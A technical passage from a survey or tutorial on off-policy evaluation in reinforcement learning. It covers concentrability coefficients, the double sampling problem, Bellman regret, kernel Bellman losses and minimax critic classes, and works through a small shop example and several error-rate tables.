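Rémi Munos began the move from supremum norms to averages in 2003 with his work on approximate dynamic programming, a family of methods that search for a good policy through repeated approximate updates. In one of these methods, approximate value iteration, each update can be a regression. Munos (2007) pointed out in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* that the usual bounds for this method required a small supremum-norm error in each round, but least-squares regression and most other supervised methods minimise an average error over the data.

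Bounds based on average errors need a measure, called a concentrability coefficient, of how the data distribution relates to the distributions that policies produce. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) defines one as the largest ratio of any one-step transition probability to the probability of the same next state under a reference distribution. With a uniform reference distribution over N states, this coefficient lies between 1 and N. In the shop, with the log as the reference distribution, it is 3. The largest ratio comes from waiting on an empty day and moving to another empty day, a transition that never occurs under the target policy.

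A learning algorithm changes its policy from round to round, so a coefficient for policy learning must cover many policies. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* therefore takes the supremum, over all sequences of m policies and all state-action pairs, of the ratio between the resulting distribution and the data distribution. The coefficient is infinite if any sequence can reach a pair that the data never includes. Evaluating a single target policy requires far less coverage, since only the pairs that policy visits matter.

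Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos showed in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (2010) that the loss depends on the expected square of a density ratio, where earlier results had used its supremum. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (2012) puts both kinds of result in one family based on Hölder's inequality. The exponents are ∞ and 1 in Munos's work, and 2 and 2 in the work of Farahmand and colleagues.

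For evaluating one policy, the improvement takes only a line to see. Applying a supremum bound to the squared residual gives

E_ν[|g|] ≤ √(E_ν[g²]) = √(E_μ[w·g²]) ≤ √‖w‖∞·‖g‖₂,

whereas Cauchy–Schwarz gives ‖w‖₂·‖g‖₂. Both use the same norm of the residual, so the second bound is never worse. In the rare-pair example, it is seven times smaller. Supremum assumptions nevertheless remain common. Uehara, Imaizumi and colleagues (2021), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Minimax Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume throughout that w is bounded.

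### The double sampling problem

The L2 norm is an average, but the obvious estimate of it is biased. The analyst sees temporal-difference errors, and squaring a noisy quantity adds its variance. As van der Laan and colleagues write the decomposition, the expected squared temporal-difference error is

‖Q − BQ‖₂² + E_μ[Var(r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)) | s, a)].

When transitions are deterministic, the second term does not affect the ranking of candidates, because it contains only the reward noise, which is the same for all of them. When transitions are random, the term depends on Q and is smaller for a candidate that assigns similar values to the possible next states, whether or not those values are right.

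The shop's only random transition follows waiting on a stocked day, so the variance term is (Q(stocked, wait) − Q(empty, order))²/48. The table compares the true Q-function, the earlier candidate and the function that minimises the expected squared temporal-difference error. The minimising function has entries 0.857, 0.429, 1.286 and 1.571, in the order of the earlier tables.

| Candidate | J(Q) | Squared residual | Variance term | Squared temporal-difference error |
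|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Q-function | 0.800 | 0 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 |
| Earlier candidate | 1.000 | 0.1483 | 0.0033 | 0.1517 |
| Minimising function | 0.857 | 0.0013 | 0.0106 | 0.0119 |

With unlimited data and no restriction on the value class, minimising the squared temporal-difference error gives a policy value of 0.857. The true Q-function has a larger error because it correctly assigns different values to stocked and empty days.

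Two independent next states sampled from the same state-action pair would solve the problem. The noise in the two temporal-difference errors would be independent, so their expected product would be the squared residual. This is called double sampling. In the shop, the analyst can multiply errors from different visits to the same pair, but with continuous states, a log rarely includes the same pair twice.

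### The Bellman regret

Fitted Q-evaluation offers a way around double sampling, because each of its rounds is an ordinary regression. Let X be a regression procedure that turns a function f into a new function Xf, which is meant to approximate Bf. Let L(X; f) be the average over the log of the squared difference between the target, r + γ·f(s′, π(s′)), and the prediction Xf(s, a). The variance of the target depends on f but not on X, so it cancels when we compare two procedures on the same f. For procedures fitted on separate data, this gives Miyaguchi's identity

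‖Xf − Bf‖₂² = E[L(X; f) − L(B; f)].

The analyst can't compute L(B; f), since B is unknown. Miyaguchi substitutes the smallest loss that any of the K candidate procedures achieves on the same f:

Bellman regret of X on f = L(X; f) − min L(A; f), over all candidates A.

To approximate the precriterion, the analyst takes the square root of the regret in each round and forms the discounted average. For an infinite horizon, a version for a single function Q compares Q with the candidate that best predicts Q's own targets. In the shop, suppose B is among the candidates and data is unlimited. The minimising function then has regret 0.0119 − 0.0106 = 0.0013, which equals its squared residual, and the true Q-function has regret zero, so the ranking is now correct.

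Other papers make similar substitutions. *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007) corrects the squared loss by subtracting the loss of the best function in an auxiliary class. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) estimates BQ for each candidate Q by regression over a small set of functions. When the candidates are models of the environment, this set consists of each model's update of Q, so it contains BQ if one of the models is correct.

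If no candidate procedure is correct, the regret is too low. With unlimited data, it equals ‖Xf − Bf‖₂² minus the smallest such value among the candidates. When all the procedures share a flaw, such as omitting an important variable, every regret can be close to zero while every residual is large. A low regret is therefore evidence that a procedure is about as good as its competitors, but little evidence that it is accurate.

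The guarantee accounts for this. Let m be the error of the best candidate procedure, measured as the largest value of ‖Xf − Bf‖₂ over all functions f between 0 and C. Miyaguchi shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's total regret is within m + s of its precriterion, where

s = C·(2·ln(2HK²/δ)/n)^(1/4).

The exponent comes from two steps. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of a variable, shows that average losses are within order C²/√n of their expected values. Taking square roots to convert squared norms to norms then turns n^(−1/2) into n^(−1/4).

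The factor of 3 comes from comparing the candidate with the lowest regret to the best one. The selected candidate's precriterion is at most its regret plus m + s. Its regret is no higher than the best candidate's regret, which is at most m + (m + s). The total is 3m + 2s. Since the link function is concave and zero at zero, the policy-value error is at most

3·Ψ_L2(m) + Ψ_L2(2s).

The factor can be 2 instead. The proof allows for a regret that is too high by m, but a missing correct procedure can only make the regret too low. So the best candidate's regret, apart from sampling error, is at most m, and the total is 2m + 2s.

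The sampling term is a bigger obstacle. With eight candidates, ten undiscounted steps, a confidence level of 95% and perfect overlap, C is 10 and ‖w‖₂ is 1. The analyst would then need about 32 billion transitions to bring the linear bound on the sampling term down to 1, which is a tenth of the range of possible policy values. Halving the bound would take 16 times as many.

### When faster rates hold

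The n^(−1/4) rate is a result of the proof technique more than of the regret itself. For two procedures X and A, the difference between their squared losses at one transition is

(Af − Xf)·(2·target − Xf − Af),

which is at most 2C·|Xf − Af| in absolute value. The losses of two procedures with similar predictions therefore rise and fall together, and their difference has little variance. Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of this, but Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, does. For a finite set of candidates it gives a sampling term of order C·√(ln(HK/δ)/n) in place of s, with any chosen factor above 2 in front of m. The constant in the sampling term grows as that factor approaches 2. In the example with eight candidates, the required number of transitions falls from tens of billions to the order of millions.

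For infinite classes, Uehara and colleagues obtain a similar improvement in their 2021 paper. They study estimators that choose Q to minimise the largest value, over critics f, of

E_n[f·(r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a))] − λ·E_n[f²],

where E_n is the average over the log and λ is positive. They call the second term a stabilizer. Without it, a larger critic always gives a larger test result, so the result depends on where the critic class happens to end. With it, and with unlimited data and unrestricted critics, the largest value is ‖Q − BQ‖₂²/(4λ). The criterion thus targets the squared L2 norm without squaring a temporal-difference error. Setting λ to one half recovers the corrected loss of Antos and colleagues.

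For classes of limited complexity, such as linear functions of a fixed number of features, the bound on the estimate's Bellman residual is of order n^(−1/4) without the stabilizer and n^(−1/2) with it, up to logarithmic factors. Both bounds require the value class to contain Q^π and the critic class to contain a fixed multiple of every candidate's Bellman residual, a form of completeness. The bound with the stabilizer also requires the critic class to contain every copy of its members shrunk toward zero, or at least toward some other fixed centre. These smaller critics matter because the best critic for a nearly correct candidate is small, and a small critic's test result has little sampling noise.

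The gain is smaller for richer classes. Suppose the number of functions needed to approximate every member of a class to within τ grows like exp(τ^(−β)), so a larger β means a richer class. For β at most 2, Uehara and colleagues derive a residual of order n^(−1/(2+β)) with the stabilizer. At β = 1 this is n^(−1/3), still better than n^(−1/4). At β = 2 it is n^(−1/4), and the general bounds no longer show an advantage, although an analysis of a particular class can give a tighter bound.

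Miyaguchi's 2026 method, which limits the critic's size by putting a floor on the divisor, also has a sampling term of order n^(−1/2), where n is the number of validation transitions. A separate term accounts for the bias of the fitted critic. If that critic misses part of the residual, more validation data will not remove the bias.

### A density ratio with infinite L2 norm

All these rates are for the residual. The linear bound converts them into rates for the policy value by multiplying by C·‖w‖₂, so it is useless when w has infinite L2 norm, though the link function can still be finite in that case.

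Consider an environment with a single state, where each action is a number u in (0, 1]. The behaviour policy draws u uniformly. The target policy also draws a uniform number but raises it to the fourth power, so its actions cluster near zero. The density ratio is

w(u) = ¼·u^(−3/4).

The density ratio integrates to 1, as it must, but the integral of its square is infinite. The target policy takes actions below a with probability a^(1/4), so 10% of its actions fall in the range that contains only the 0.01% of logged actions nearest zero.

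Now choose a critic f that equals w for actions above a and zero below. The remainder and the critic have norms

‖w − f‖₁ = a^(1/4) and ‖f‖₂ = √((a^(−1/2) − 1)/8) ≤ a^(−1/4)/√8.

Substituting these into the definition of the link function gives

Ψ_L2(y) ≤ C·{C·a^(1/4) + y·a^(−1/4)/√8}.

Lowering the cut-off a shrinks the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at a^(1/2) = y/(√8·C), which gives a bound of about 1.19·C²·√(y/C).

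No other choice of critic could improve on the square root. The function g that equals C for actions below (y/C)² and zero elsewhere has L2 norm y, and C times the average of w·g is C²·√(y/C). The link function is at least C times the average of w·g for any g within the two limits, so it lies between 1 and 1.19 times C²·√(y/C).

The other two critic spaces have exact formulas for the same density ratio.

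| Critic space | Link function | Reduction in the dual norm needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | C²·(y/C) | 2 times |
| L2 | 1 to 1.19 times C²·(y/C)^(1/2) | About 4 times |
| L∞ | C²·(y/C)^(1/4) | 16 times |

With L2 critics, a residual of order n^(−1/2) now gives a policy-value error of order n^(−1/4), and a residual of order n^(−1/4) gives n^(−1/8). Halving the sampling term therefore takes 16 times as much data at the n^(−1/4) rate and 256 times as much at the n^(−1/8) rate. Miyaguchi's stated rate for regret minimisation is infinite here because it includes ‖w‖₂, but the preceding step in the proof uses the link function itself and remains valid.

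An analyst could notice this kind of tail by computing the effective sample size on growing portions of the log. For these weights it grows in proportion to √n, so it becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the data. Van der Laan and colleagues recommend tempering estimated weights, which means raising them to the power 1/T and rescaling them to average 1. With T = 2, the weights in the example become ⅝·u^(−3/8), whose L2 norm is 1.25. But the 0.01% of the log nearest zero then receives 0.3% of the total weight instead of 10%, so a large residual there would hardly affect the weighted average, even though it could account for most of the policy-value error.

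## Kernel spaces: a smaller set of smooth test functions

With L2 critics, the analyst cannot compute the largest test result directly from a log, because the unit ball includes functions irregular enough to match the noise in every logged transition separately. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) gives such functions a very large or infinite norm, so its unit ball contains only smooth critics. The largest test result over this ball, called the dual norm, has a simple formula that the analyst can estimate without double sampling. However, the density ratio w has a larger norm in the RKHS than in L2, and for common kernels this norm is infinite if w has a jump.

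### Eigenfunctions and eigenvalues

A kernel κ(x, z) measures the similarity of two state-action pairs x and z. It is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that the sum of c_i·c_j·κ(x_i, x_j) is never negative for any finite set of pairs and any weights c_i. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − z|²/ℓ²), equals 1 when the pairs coincide and is close to 0 when their distance is well above the bandwidth ℓ. For a fixed z, it is a bump-shaped function of x centred at z. Its RKHS consists of weighted sums of these bumps and their limits.

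A second description is more useful for error bounds. By Mercer's theorem, a continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set has the form

κ(x, z) = Σ λ_j·e_j(x)·e_j(z).

The eigenfunctions e_j have mean square 1 under μ, and the average product of any two different ones is zero. The eigenvalues λ_j are positive, and their sum equals the average of κ(x, x) over the log. Miyaguchi scales the kernel so that κ(x, x) is at most 1, so the eigenvalues add up to at most 1 and must shrink towards zero.

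Any critic in the space is a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients f_j = E_μ[f·e_j]. Its squared norm is

‖f‖_κ² = Σ f_j²/λ_j,

so a component with a small eigenvalue is expensive. For the dual norm, let g_j be the coefficients of a residual g. The test result is

E_μ[f·g] = Σ f_j·g_j = Σ (f_j/√λ_j)·(√λ_j·g_j).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖f‖_κ times the square root of Σ λ_j·g_j². Choosing f_j proportional to λ_j·g_j reaches that limit, so

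‖g‖_κ*² = Σ λ_j·g_j².

The RKHS norm divides squared coefficients by the eigenvalues, and the dual norm multiplies them by the same eigenvalues. If every eigenvalue were 1, both would be the L2 norm, but Feng, Li and Liu (2019) point out in *A Kernel Loss for Solving the Bellman Equation* that the sum defining the kernel could then diverge. No eigenvalue exceeds 1, so the RKHS norm is at least as large as the L2 norm and the dual norm is at most as large. An RKHS is therefore less expressive than L2.

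For typical kernels, the largest eigenvalues belong to smooth functions. If the states lie on a circle, the logged data cover it uniformly, and the kernel depends only on the distance between states, the eigenfunctions are a constant and waves with k cycles around the circle. A Sobolev kernel of order s, whose norm measures the size of a function's first s derivatives, has eigenvalues proportional to k^(−2s). For a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth ℓ wrapped around the circle, the eigenvalues are proportional to exp(−ℓ²k²/4). A residual with ten cycles therefore has a smaller dual norm than one of equal height with a single cycle. With a Sobolev kernel, it is 10 times smaller for s = 1 and 100 times smaller for s = 2. With a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is one radian, it is about 240,000 times smaller.

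### The kernel Bellman loss

Writing each coefficient g_j as an average under μ turns the dual norm into a double average:

‖g‖_κ*² = Σ λ_j·E[e_j(x)·g(x)]·E[e_j(z)·g(z)] = E[κ(x, z)·g(x)·g(z)],

where x and z are independent draws from μ. The eigenfunctions have disappeared, so the analyst only needs the kernel. When g is the Bellman residual of a candidate, this is the kernel Bellman loss of Feng and colleagues. If the kernel has a complete set of eigenfunctions with positive eigenvalues, the loss is zero only for Q^π, at least on the pairs that the log covers.

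To estimate the loss, replace each residual with the observed temporal-difference error d_i:

(1/n²)·Σ κ(x_i, x_j)·d_i·d_j, summed over all i and j.

This avoids the double sampling problem because almost every product d_i·d_j comes from two different transitions. If those transitions are independent, the expected value of d_i·d_j given the two pairs is the product of the pairs' residuals. The kernel lets visits to similar pairs serve as approximate repeat visits to the same pair.

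The terms with i = j still contain squared errors, but they are only n of the n² terms. The bias they add shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas the bias of the average squared temporal-difference error does not shrink as n grows. Dropping these terms gives an unbiased estimate, called a U-statistic, and keeping them gives a V-statistic. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) mostly uses the V-statistic, because the U-statistic can be negative, which makes it an unstable objective to minimise.

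The shop example shows how quickly the bias fades as the number of transitions, n, grows. The kernel here equals 1 for identical state-action pairs and 0 otherwise, and the transitions are assumed to be independent. The true Q-function has an expected loss of 0.0133/n, all from the terms with i = j. The function that minimises the squared temporal-difference error has an expected loss of 0.0119/n from those terms, plus 0.00028·(1 − 1/n) from the rest. This wrong function therefore has the lower expected loss only when there are six transitions or fewer.

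Feng and colleagues tested the loss on a five-state problem where standard methods fail, with random transitions and a value function that is linear in three weights. With 2,000 transitions, minimising the kernel loss recovered the correct weights. Fitted value iteration, the state-value counterpart of fitted Q-iteration, diverged, and minimising the squared temporal-difference error gave the wrong weights. In a second problem, with a neural network as the value function, the kernel loss tracked the true error of the value function during training, while the squared temporal-difference error did not.

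The first experiment used a linear kernel, the inner product of two feature vectors. This kernel has at most as many eigenfunctions as there are features, so its critics are linear functions of the features. The kernel worked because the value function was linear in the same features. In general, the space of such critics is not dense, and a candidate can have zero loss and still give the wrong policy value.

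### An example with two eigenfunctions

Suppose the log divides evenly between two regions. The first eigenfunction is the constant 1, with eigenvalue 0.9. The second is 1 in the first region and −1 in the second, with eigenvalue 0.1. The kernel then equals 1 for two pairs in the same region and 0.8 for two in different regions.

Let w be 1.8 in the first region and 0.2 in the second, so its coefficients are 1 and 0.8. Its squared RKHS norm is 1/0.9 + 0.64/0.1 = 7.51, so its RKHS norm is 2.74. Its L2 norm is 1.28. A residual of 0.1 in the first region and −0.1 in the second has coefficients 0 and 0.1, so its dual norm is √(0.1 × 0.01) = 0.032. A residual of 0.1 everywhere has coefficients 0.1 and 0, so its dual norm is √(0.9 × 0.01) = 0.095. The table gives the bounds for f = w, leaving out C.

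| Residual | True error | Kernel critics | L2 critics | L1 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in the first region, −0.1 in the second | 0.08 | 0.087 | 0.128 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 in both regions | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.128 | 0.1 |

The kernel bound is the tightest of the three for the first residual and the loosest for the second. L2 critics give both residuals the same bound because their mean squares are equal. Using the kernel means assuming that a residual matters less if it changes sign between regions than if it is constant.

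By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the kernel bound is at least Σ |w_j·g_j|, and it equals this sum when each eigenvalue is proportional to |w_j|/|g_j|. A kernel therefore gives a tighter bound when its eigenvalues are large for components that are large in the density ratio and small in the residual. Smooth kernels work well when the density ratio is smooth and the residual is rough. They give loose bounds when a candidate is slightly too high everywhere, because that residual is as smooth as possible and excluding rough functions from the critic space does not tighten the bound.

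### Density ratios with jumps

Many target policies act on a threshold, such as ordering stock when it falls below ten units. The density ratio then jumps at the threshold. Miyaguchi notes that a bounded density ratio with a jump has a finite L2 norm but an infinite norm in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel. This makes the linear bound infinite, but the link function still falls to zero as the residual does, though more slowly.

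Return to the circle, and suppose the target policy visits only one half of it, evenly. Then w is 2 on that half and 0 on the other. Let the critic f equal w except within a distance of order b from each jump, where it changes smoothly between 2 and 0. The L1 distance ‖w − f‖₁ is of order b. The s-th derivative of f is of order b^(−s) over a stretch of length b, so for a Sobolev kernel of order s,

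‖f‖_κ is of order √(b·b^(−2s)) = b^(1/2−s).

Substituting both into the definition of the link function gives a bound of order

C·{C·b + y·b^(1/2−s)}.

The two terms balance when b^(s+1/2) = y/C, so the link function is at most of order

C²·(y/C)^(2/(2s+1)).

No better choice of critic would improve the exponent. For s = 1, consider a residual that equals C inside the visited half within distance b of its boundary, and −C within the same distance outside it. The two parts cancel in any average over a wider region, so the dual norm is only of order C·b^(3/2). The target policy visits only one part, so the policy-value error is of order C²·b, which matches the formula. For larger s, a residual with more sign changes has the same effect. Such residuals can occur in practice. If BQ also jumps at the threshold, a regression that smooths over the jump will be too high on one side and too low on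 the other.

For a Gaussian kernel, approximating a jump to within b requires waves with up to about 1/b cycles, whose eigenvalues are of order exp(−ℓ²/(4b²)). The norm of f therefore grows like exp(ℓ²/(8b²)). If b is ℓ/(2·√ln(C/y)), this norm is √(C/y), and the term containing y is negligible for small y. The remaining term makes the link function of order

C²·ℓ/√ln(C/y).

A much smaller b would push the norm above C/y and make the bound useless. On an interval instead of a circle, the exact formula changes, but the dependence on y is still logarithmic.

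| Critic space | Link function for a jump, with t = y/C | Reduction in the dual norm needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Order t | 2 times |
| Sobolev, s = 1 | Order t^(2/3) | 2.8 times |
| Sobolev, s = 2 | Order t^(2/5) | 5.7 times |
| Sobolev, s = 3 | Order t^(2/7) | 11 times |
| Gaussian | Order 1/√ln(1/t) | A million times, starting from t = 0.01 |

The exponent for a jump across a smooth boundary depends on s in the same way in higher dimensions, but a Sobolev space in d dimensions is an RKHS only if s is greater than d/2. In ten dimensions, s must exceed 5, so the exponent is below 2/11, and halving the bound requires reducing the dual norm by a factor of more than 45.

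An analyst who knows the behaviour policy can avoid some of this loss. The density ratio w is the product of a ratio of state visits and a ratio of action probabilities, ρ(s, a), and a threshold policy always makes ρ jump. Replacing the kernel κ(x, z) with ρ(x)·κ(x, z)·ρ(z) gives critics of the form ρ·f, where f is in the original RKHS. If the ratio of state visits is smooth enough to be in that RKHS, w has a finite norm in the new space. The new critics are also zero on actions that the target policy never takes. However, the new kernel loss multiplies each temporal-difference error by ρ, which makes it noisier when the behaviour policy rarely takes the target policy's actions.

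### Bandwidth as a choice of expressiveness

A narrower Gaussian kernel allows critics that vary over shorter distances, but without rescaling it is not more expressive than a wider one in the strict sense. Each kernel's eigenvalues add up to 1, so the narrower kernel has larger eigenvalues for rapid waves and smaller ones for slow waves. Multiplying a kernel by a constant doesn't affect the bound, so the analyst can rescale the narrower kernel. On the circle, if it is rescaled so that both kernels have the same eigenvalue for the constant function, all its other eigenvalues are larger than the wider kernel's, which makes it more expressive in the strict sense.

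A very wide kernel is close to 1 for any two pairs, so the dual norm is almost the absolute value of the average residual, as if the constant function were the only critic. In the shop example, using this critic to choose among constants gave a policy value of 1.0 instead of the correct 0.8. A narrow kernel has nearly equal eigenvalues for all but the most rapid waves. If w and the residual contain few rapid waves, the bound approaches the L2 bound. In the two-region example, reducing the kernel between regions from 0.8 to 0 makes both eigenvalues 0.5, and the bound equals the L2 bound.

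The double-sampling problem returns when the kernel is too narrow. With a finite log and continuous states, such a kernel is almost zero for any two distinct logged state-action pairs. The V-statistic is then approximately the average squared temporal-difference error divided by n, so it ranks candidates with the same bias as that squared error. The U-statistic is close to zero for every candidate.

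The number of dimensions determines how soon this happens. If μ is uniform on a d-dimensional unit cube and the residual varies little over distances of order ℓ, the residual's squared dual norm is about (ℓ·√π)^d times its mean square. With ℓ = 0.1, 480 transitions, and noise with the same mean square as the residual, the squared dual norm in three dimensions is 2.7 times the noise term from i = j, but in five dimensions it is only about one-twelfth of that term.

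Because the link function depends on the unknown w, the analyst cannot pick the best bandwidth by computing the bound for each one. Choosing the kernel with the smallest loss is not enough either, since a small loss may just mean that the critics are insensitive. *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports relatively tight intervals for critic bandwidths between 0.1 and 0.5 in a pendulum-balancing task. If the analyst chooses the critic space using the same data as the loss, the paper's guarantee does not apply unless the error bound accounts for that choice. Using separate data to choose the space avoids the problem.

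### How quickly the loss converges

Unlike the Bellman regret, the kernel loss does not need a candidate procedure to stand in for the unknown operator B. It can detect a flaw that all the candidates share, provided that the critics can. Miyaguchi's guarantee for choosing the candidate with the smallest total kernel loss has no factor of 3. The policy-value error is at most

Ψ_κ(smallest precriterion) + Ψ_κ(2s′), where s′ = C·(4·ln(2HK/δ)/n)^(1/4),

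for K candidates, H steps and probability at least 1 − δ. This sampling term has the same slow n^(−1/4) rate as the one for L2 critics.

The rate comes from a 2020 paper by Feng and colleagues, which uses one of Hoeffding's inequalities to show that, for independent transitions, the kernel loss is within order n^(−1/2) of the squared dual norm. Miyaguchi then takes square roots, using the fact that √a and √b never differ by more than √|a − b|. This bound can be loose. If the squared dual norm is 0.04 and the estimate is 0.05, their square roots differ by 0.024, but the bound is 0.1.

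Theorem 5.1 in the 2021 paper by Feng and colleagues works with the square root of the loss from the start and has a rate of n^(−1/2). But it does not compare that square root with the dual norm under μ. It compares it with a "semi-expected" loss, which replaces each temporal-difference error with the true residual but keeps the logged state-action pairs fixed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

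√(2c·ln(2/δ)/n),

where c is the largest possible value of κ(x, x) times the squared noise in the temporal-difference error. The theorem thus controls the noise in rewards and next states, but not how well the logged pairs represent μ. If a behaviour policy stayed in one corner of the state space, the semi-expected loss could be zero while the residual was large everywhere else.

This narrower claim needs much weaker assumptions. The behaviour policy may be unknown, change over time and depend on the full history. The only requirement is that a given state-action pair always leads to the same distribution of rewards and next states, whatever came before. The noise then averages out even though the state-action pairs depend on one another.

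For independent transitions, the same proof also gives the n^(−1/2) rate for the dual norm itself. Each transition contributes the function d_i·κ(x_i, ·) to the RKHS. The norm of the average of these functions is the square root of the V-statistic, and the norm of their expected value is the dual norm of the residual. By the triangle inequality, the two norms differ by no more than the distance between the average and the expected value. If temporal-difference errors never exceed C in absolute value, each function is within 2C of the expected value. The inequality that Feng and colleagues use for averages in a Hilbert space then bounds the difference by

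2C·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n).

The n^(−1/4) rate is therefore slower than necessary for independent data. The earlier example had eight candidates, ten undiscounted steps and 95% confidence. If every step's density ratio in that example has an RKHS norm of 2, reducing the linear bound on the sampling term to 1 takes about 830 billion transitions at Miyaguchi's rate and about 10 million at the faster rate.

The benefit is smaller when w has a jump. With a Sobolev kernel of order 1, a sampling error of order n^(−1/2) in the dual norm then adds a term of order n^(−1/3) to the policy-value bound, and a sampling error of order n^(−1/4) adds a term of order n^(−1/6).

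Computation can also limit the use of kernels. The loss sums over all pairs of transitions, so 480 transitions require 230,400 products for each candidate in each round, and a million transitions require a trillion. Feng and colleagues use small random batches when they minimise the loss by gradient descent.

### Kernels for the reward function

An RKHS can also serve as the value class, which has the opposite effect on what must be assumed about the density ratio. *Kernel-based off-policy estimation without overlap* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2023) studies single-step decisions, where the Q-function is just the expected reward. It assumes that this function has an RKHS norm of at most R, but does not require the density ratio to be bounded or to have a finite L2 norm.

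For rewards with constant noise variance v, they find the smallest achievable mean squared error up to a constant factor. One part comes from sampling the states and is of order 1/n. The other part is, within a factor of 2,

Σ min(v·w_j²/n, R²·λ_j·w_j²).

The first quantity in each minimum is the error from estimating one component of the reward function from noisy data. The second is the error from ignoring that component, which cannot be large if the eigenvalue is small. The eigenvalues multiply the squared coefficients of w here, as in the dual norm, whereas with kernel critics they divide them. A rough density ratio therefore increases the error bound much more when the critics are smooth than when the reward function is smooth.

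When the noise variance is constant, the optimal estimator fits the reward function by kernel ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared RKHS norm), then averages the fitted function over the target policy's actions in a second set of logged states. It does not require the behaviour policy, and knowing that policy would reduce the error by at most a constant factor. The penalty has to be v/(R²·n), which is smaller than the best penalty for predicting rewards. Cross-validation smooths too much because it selects the penalty for prediction.

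In one of their examples, the state x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the log includes the reward with probability (1 − x)^α. The aim is to estimate the average reward over all states. The density ratio has an infinite L2 norm when α is at least 1. With a first-order Sobolev space, the best possible mean squared error is of order 1/n for α below 1 and n^(−3/(α+2)) for α above 1. For α = 2, this is n^(−3/4), and in simulations the error fell at an estimated rate of n^(−0.76). Weighting each reward by the inverse of its probability of being logged gave erratic results.

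Estimation can be possible even when no density ratio exists. If actions are continuous and the target policy picks a single action in each state, a behaviour policy that draws actions from a continuous distribution will almost never choose that action. The coefficient w_j is still defined, because it is the average of e_j under the target policy. For uniform logged actions and a reward function with s derivatives, Mou and colleagues show that the worst-case mean squared error is of order n^(d/(2s)−1), where d is the dimension of the action space and s is more than half the combined dimension of states and actions. With one-dimensional states and actions and s = 2, this is again n^(−3/4). Assuming a smooth reward function lets the analyst learn about an action from nearby ones, so the result is only as reliable as the assumed limit R.

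## Restricted and learned critic classes in minimax estimators

A Gaussian kernel's RKHS can approximate any density ratio, although some ratios require critics with very large norms. Many methods use critic classes that cannot do this, such as a short list of test functions, linear combinations of a few features, or neural networks of a fixed size. Small classes are easier to search and need less data, but they can let a candidate pass every test and still give the wrong policy value, even with unlimited data.

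### The error floor

The general bound needs a norm on the critics. For a finite list of critics f₁, …, f_K, consider all their linear combinations, and let the norm of a combination be the smallest sum of absolute coefficients that produces it. The dual norm of a residual is then the largest absolute test result on the list. For any combination f = Σ c_k·f_k, Miyaguchi's bound becomes

|J(Q) − J(π)| ≤ C·{C·‖w − f‖₁ + (Σ|c_k|)·max |E_μ[f_k·(Q − BQ)]|}.

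If every test result is zero, only the first term remains. Its smallest possible value, C² times the L1 distance from w to F, is the error floor. In the shop example, constant critics had a floor of 4, and the table compares them with other choices.

| Critics | L1 distance from w | Error floor |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1 | 4 |
| All functions of the state alone | 1 | 4 |
| Multiples of one function: 1 for the target policy's action, 0 for the other | 0.4 | 1.6 |
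| All functions that are 0 for the other action | 0 | 0 |

Policy values in the shop lie between 0 and 2, so a floor of 4 gives no information. Functions of the state alone are no better than constants because, in each state, w is positive for one action and zero for the other, and the log includes both actions equally often. Moving such a critic closer to w for one action moves it away from w by the same amount for the other.

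For the single critic in the third row, suppose a candidate assigns 2.0 to ordering on an empty day and 1.0 to the other three pairs. Its residuals are 1.5 for ordering on an empty day, −0.75 for waiting on a stocked day and zero elsewhere. Stocked days are twice as common in the log, so the residuals cancel and the test result is exactly zero. But the candidate's policy value is 2.0 and the true value is 0.8, an error of 1.2. The largest absolute residual, 1.5, can replace one factor of C in the floor, which gives 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, equal to the error.

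A wide enough neural network critic can approximate any density ratio, so the error floor shrinks as the network grows. But the analyst usually searches for the worst critic by gradient ascent, which may stop before finding it. The measured residual is then too small, and the bound no longer holds.

### Learning a Q-function or a density ratio

Minimax Q-function learning, which Uehara and colleagues introduced in 2020, chooses the Q in the value class that minimises

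max over f in F of |E_μ[f·(Q(s, a) − r − γ·Q(s′, π(s′)))]|.

Its main guarantee requires w to be in the convex hull of the critic class, or in other words, to be a weighted average of critics. The policy-value error is then at most C times the largest test result. This is the bound above with no remainder and coefficients that add up to 1. If w is outside the hull but is still a linear combination of critics, the bound is multiplied by the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

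One of the paper's examples uses a separate critic for each state-action pair, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere. If the value class contains every function, this gives the same estimate as estimating the transition and reward probabilities from the log and solving the Bellman equation. In the shop, writing w as a combination of these critics takes coefficients that add up to 3.6 + 1.2 = 4.8. The paper suggests scaling the critics by an upper limit on w, which would be 3.6, but this is less than 4.8, so w remains outside the hull.

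Minimax weight learning reverses the roles. The candidates are now weight functions v, the critics are Q-functions, and the estimate of the policy value is C·E_μ[v·r]. The test result for a critic f is

L(v, f) = E_μ[v·(f(s, a) − γ·f(s′, π(s′)))] − E[f(s₁, π(s₁))]/C,

where s₁ is the starting state. The true density ratio gives zero for every f. When f is Q^π, the first term equals E_μ[v·r] and the second equals J(π)/C, so C·L(v, Q^π) is exactly the error of the estimate. The error is therefore at most C times the largest absolute test result if the convex hull of the critics contains Q^π.

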